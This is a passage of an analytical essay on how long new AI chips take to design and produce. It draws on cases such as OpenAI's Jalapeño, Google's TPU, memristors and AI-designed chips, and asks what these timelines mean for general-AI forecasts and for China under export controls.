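Jalapeño, OpenAI's digital chip for inference, shows how long it takes to develop and produce a new chip when nearly everything goes well. According to Shan, Xie and Nanos's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), hiring began in mid-2024 and the design reached tape-out in November 2025. Samples were running large models by summer 2026, but most production is scheduled for the end of 2027. That is about three and a half years from first hiring to most production, for a rich company with an experienced partner, Broadcom, and models ready to run.

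### The TPU and the memristor

Google first considered a custom chip in 2006 and decided against it, because spare capacity in its data centres could run the few suitable programs almost for free. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. Google then set out to build a chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. Jouppi and colleagues report that it designed, verified, built and deployed this chip, the first TPU, in 15 months.

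Google's TPU team saved time by changing as little as possible outside the chip. It used a 28-nanometre process, like that of NVIDIA's K80, and put the chip on a card that fitted a disk slot in Google's existing servers. It also left out support for sparse networks to finish sooner. *An in-depth look at Google’s first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) reports that the first batch needed no corrections. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) quotes an engineer who had expected to build fewer than 10,000 of the chips. Google, which was its own customer, built more than 100,000.

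The first TPU could only run trained models. In late 2014, while the factory was making it, the engineers realised that training was the bigger limit, so they designed the second TPU to both train and run models. They gave up the last 10 to 20% of possible optimisation so that a change in models wouldn't make the chip obsolete within a year. TPUs took more than a decade to reach their current share of about 19% of the world's AI computing capacity.

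The memristor needed new materials as well as a new design. According to Communications of the ACM, HP tried an enormous number of device types, often with inconsistent results, before it could explain in 2006 what was happening inside them. It announced the memristor in 2008. In 2010 it aimed to sell a memory chip in about three years, according to Scientific American's *Flash in the Can*. That year it also signed an agreement with the memory maker Hynix to develop the materials and manufacturing steps (LaPedus, 2010).

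HP and Hynix then planned to launch memristor memory in summer 2013 but postponed it, according to eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut*. The new date was 2014 at the earliest. Stan Williams, who led HP's research, said any chip factory could make memristors tomorrow and blamed the delay on economics, investment and the readiness of the market (TechSpot's *HP pushing back memristor technology debut until at least 2014*). HP never launched its replacement for flash memory. Flash also kept getting cheaper, so memristor memory had to compete with a falling price.

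Memristors for AI have had similar delays. TetraMem started in 2018 (RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*) and once expected mass production around the end of 2023 (eeNews Europe's *Analog-in-memory AI processor startup uses memristors*). In 2026 it announced that its MLX200 chip worked on a commercial 22-nanometre process and that evaluation kits would follow in the second half of the year. Hynix, now SK hynix, is also still at the experimental stage. Its chip with TetraMem would peak at about 2.54 trillion operations a second, which Shilov puts at a sixteenth of Microsoft's requirement for an AI laptop.

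These are only two cases, and Google had far more money for its chip than TetraMem has. Still, a new material adds work that a new circuit doesn't, because the factory has to change its process and prove that the devices last. When Stanford University (2025) announced a 3D chip made in a commercial American factory, Mark Nelson, one of the researchers, called the move from an academic concept to commercial production "an enormous challenge".

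### Where today's candidates stand

| Chip | Stage reached | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Extropic Z1 (probabilistic) | Tape-out by summer 2026 | Early access in 2027 |
| Normal Computing CN101 (thermodynamic) | Tape-out in 2025 | Third chip in late 2027 or early 2028 |
| TetraMem MLX200 (memristor) | Working silicon | Evaluation kits in late 2026 |
| Intel Loihi 2 (spiking) | Research chip since 2021 | No product announced |
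| BrainChip AKD1500 (spiking) | Commercial product | Volume production planned for 2026 |
| IMChip (magnetic memristor) | Prototype devices | First silicon around 2028 |

The dates for Extropic and Normal Computing are the companies' own and may slip, as HP's did. ARIA, a British government research agency, is also interested in Normal Computing, as its *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) shows. The dates for BrainChip and IMChip, which was founded in 2024, come from Peddie's *Neuromorphic, the other AI processor*. Peddie expects neuromorphic chips to do best in small devices and to complement existing AI hardware in the near term. BrainChip is furthest along partly because it aims at sensors and cars, where a small chip is enough.

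The Z1 uses ordinary transistors, as the TPU does, but developers can't move their existing models onto it as they can with the TPU. Memristor chips could in principle run an adapted version of today's models, but their makers have to master a new device. None of the candidates above has both of the TPU's advantages for large models.

Extropic's planned cluster would contain about 3,700 chips, while Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. The possible $75 million from the US government is less than a fifth of the cost Krishna and colleagues give for designing one leading-edge chip. Extropic may need much less, because the Z1 is small and its circuits suit older production lines. Its next chip, the Z1.5, is supposed to be made in an American factory, but Extropic has given no date.

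### A tenfold lead over a moving target

If GPUs improve by a factor of r each year, a new chip that starts with a lead of L and doesn't improve loses it after:

years = ln(L) / ln(r)

If energy efficiency keeps improving at Epoch AI's rate of 1.4 times a year, a tenfold lead for a new kind of chip would last 6.8 years. Recent gains in inference have been larger. Shan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system delivers 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation's GB200. If that gain took two years and the pace continued, the lead would last 2.7 years.

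| Years until the new chip is in volume | Lead left if GPUs improve 1.4 times a year | Lead left if they improve 5.4 times every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.06 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for the new chip, because it extrapolates from a single jump that includes better memory and software as well as better circuits.

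Suppose a test chip uses a tenth of the energy of today's best GPU and takes four years to reach volume production. If GPUs improve at the slower rate, its lead will have shrunk to 2.6-fold by then. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, where GPUs use 41% of the power, replacing them with the new chip would raise total computation by about a third (Amdahl's law). If effective compute is growing tenfold a year, that gain equals about a month and a half of growth.

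Jalapeño has already run into this problem. It beat NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in output per megawatt, but Shan and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the real competitor is Rubin, which has started shipping. They found that Jalapeño also beat Rubin's published results, based on figures that OpenAI supplied and they partly checked in OpenAI's laboratory. By specification, though, a revised Jalapeño does about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule and a Rubin chip about 15 to 19 trillion, so the hardware is close in efficiency.

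A developer can protect its lead by improving its chip as fast as NVIDIA improves its own. Google has done this by releasing one TPU after another. A start-up has to sell enough of its first chip, or raise enough money from investors, to pay for the second and third.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

AI might shorten the wait by designing the chips. Google's best-known attempt, now called AlphaChip, decides where a chip's large blocks go, which is one step in the design. A neural network places the blocks one at a time. Software then estimates the layout's wire length and crowding, and reinforcement learning trains the network to reduce both. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the method produced layouts in under six hours, and that these matched or beat those of human experts.

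Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments with Google's public code in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, but couldn't confirm the result. Google's team had objected that an earlier version of the study skipped pre-training, used too little computing power and tested outdated designs. The updated version uses Google's own pre-trained network, allows twice the recommended number of training rounds and adds designs for a 7-nanometre process. Human experts and simulated annealing still did better than Google's method. Simulated annealing, an older method that tries random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time, also used far less computing power.

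*Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an even larger gap with commercial software. Google's method needed 32 hours, simulated annealing 12.5 hours and a commercial tool from Cadence three minutes, according to figures that the chip-design expert Igor Markov took from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues.

Google says chips around the world use AlphaChip's layouts, which would make the method useful but not necessarily the best. The full data and code were still not public in November 2025, so the independent evidence favours the older tools. Whether AlphaChip is better matters little for the date of general AI. Placing blocks is one of many steps in chip design, and making it instant would hardly shorten a process that lasts 18 months or more.

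### Chips designed by AI agents

Newer systems use language models to do the whole design. In December 2025 Verkor's Design Conductor turned a 219-word description into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and the team reported a design file, not a manufactured chip.

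By May 2026 an updated system had designed part of an AI accelerator in 80 hours. The circuit compresses a language model's key-value cache 4.3-fold and calculates attention from the compressed data. Google had announced the compression method six weeks earlier, so the system turned a published idea into a hardware design much faster than a human team normally would. The system laid the design out for an FPGA but tested it only in simulation. As a chip, it would take up 5.7 square millimetres. A shortage of servers limited the full-model test to 64 tokens of context, so many bugs could remain undiscovered.

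Architect Labs announced a complete accelerator, Redwood, in August 2026. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The reported 3.4-fold gain in performance per watt over NVIDIA's Jetson is projected from FPGA measurements, according to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*. The Jetson is already a real product, while Redwood could lose part of that gain in manufacturing.

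OpenAI's Jalapeño inference processor is the best evidence from a large manufactured chip of how much AI can speed up chip design. OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from its own models. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they include the time spent hiring the team. OpenAI credits AI with shrinking one kind of arithmetic unit by 8% and another by 10%. How much time AI saved is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 1.5 to 2 years as the usual design time, but notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from other customers' chips.

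AI tools for chip design are spreading. The design-software company Synopsys planned to release seven agents by the end of 2026, as Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) describes AI as cutting the design cycle from 18–24 months to less than a year. It also reports a $4 billion valuation for Ricursive, a start-up from the AlphaChip team. It identifies data as the main obstacle, because companies keep most real designs secret. Lack of data could be a bigger problem for p-bits and memristors, because few designs for them exist.

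AI may help even more with software. OpenAI's coding agent wrote the low-level programs that run DeepSeek's models on Jalapeño, without help from the company's specialists. If agents can do this for any chip, new chips will no longer need years of work to match NVIDIA's software. But an agent can't make a model run on a chip that has too few connections for it.

### What faster design leaves untouched

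*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI could improve the software, improve chip technology, or help to produce more chips. Each can lead to better or more numerous AI systems, which can make the next improvement sooner.

Better software takes effect faster than better chip designs or more chips, because a new algorithm can run on existing chips the same day. A better chip design has to be manufactured first. Producing more chips can mean building new factories and the machines inside them, which takes years unless robots can do much of the work.

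AI agents like Design Conductor speed up only part of the second process. Of the roughly 41 months from Jalapeño's first hires to high-volume production, about 16 came before tape-out. Even if AI had eliminated those 16 months, the project would still have taken 25, making it only 1.6 times as fast. Design takes an even smaller share of the time for a memristor. AI could suggest better materials, but somebody would still have to make them and find out how they age.

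Automated design also helps NVIDIA. If it makes GPUs improve twice as much each year, a rival chip's lead disappears sooner. But automated design could also make unusual chips cheap enough to try. Many companies that would never pay for a full design team could afford two architects and a few weeks of computing to take a design at least as far as an FPGA prototype.

### Short and long timelines

If Extropic's first Z1 clusters work well in 2027 and the company starts designing a much larger chip at the beginning of 2028, that chip would reach high volume in mid-2031 at Jalapeño's pace. Developers would also need a competitive model for it. If Patel is right that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, the chip would come too late to make that happen sooner. Memristor chips would probably come even later.

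Once general AI exists, a new kind of chip might still help it spread much faster than it would on GPUs alone. A company might be able to serve ten times as many people with the same electricity, or put a capable model in a robot that has no connection to a data centre.

If general AI arrives in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, there would be time for two or three more chip generations after 2031. Researchers could find out which algorithms suit the hardware, and ordinary silicon might be close to its limits by then. A new kind of chip could then bring general AI years sooner, especially if growth in spending and power had slowed. The value of working on these chips therefore depends partly on general AI being a long way off.

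Digital chips that run existing models are an exception. One such chip, Jalapeño, could add to OpenAI's computing capacity in 2027, which is soon enough to matter even on a short timeline. But existing forecasts of hardware progress may already include the capacity it would add.

### Chips from older production lines

The comparison is different for a country that can't buy the best GPUs. The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Chinese factories can still make large numbers of chips on older processes, and some of the unconventional designs need nothing newer. Peking University's brain-surface chip, for example, uses a 40-nanometre process.

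A chip for China can also be less efficient and still be useful. If the best accelerator a Chinese laboratory could get were a quarter as efficient as Rubin, a chip half as efficient as Rubin would double what the laboratory could do with the same power, though it would be useless to an American company. Export controls could therefore keep an unconventional chip worthwhile for longer.

But Rui Ma found that China's AI centres can take electricity for granted. If that's right, a new chip would help China more by doing more computation for each wafer from an older factory than by saving energy. Nobody has shown such a gain for large language models. China's published memristor chips have very small arrays. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, would need about 44,000 chips even with TetraMem's larger, 12-nanometre MLX300.

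Tsinghua's Tianjic and similar brain-inspired chips have the same problem of scale, and training would still depend on GPUs or digital accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend. For the next few years, older production lines are more likely to give China efficient chips for robots, sensors and scientific calculations than a way around the restrictions on frontier AI.
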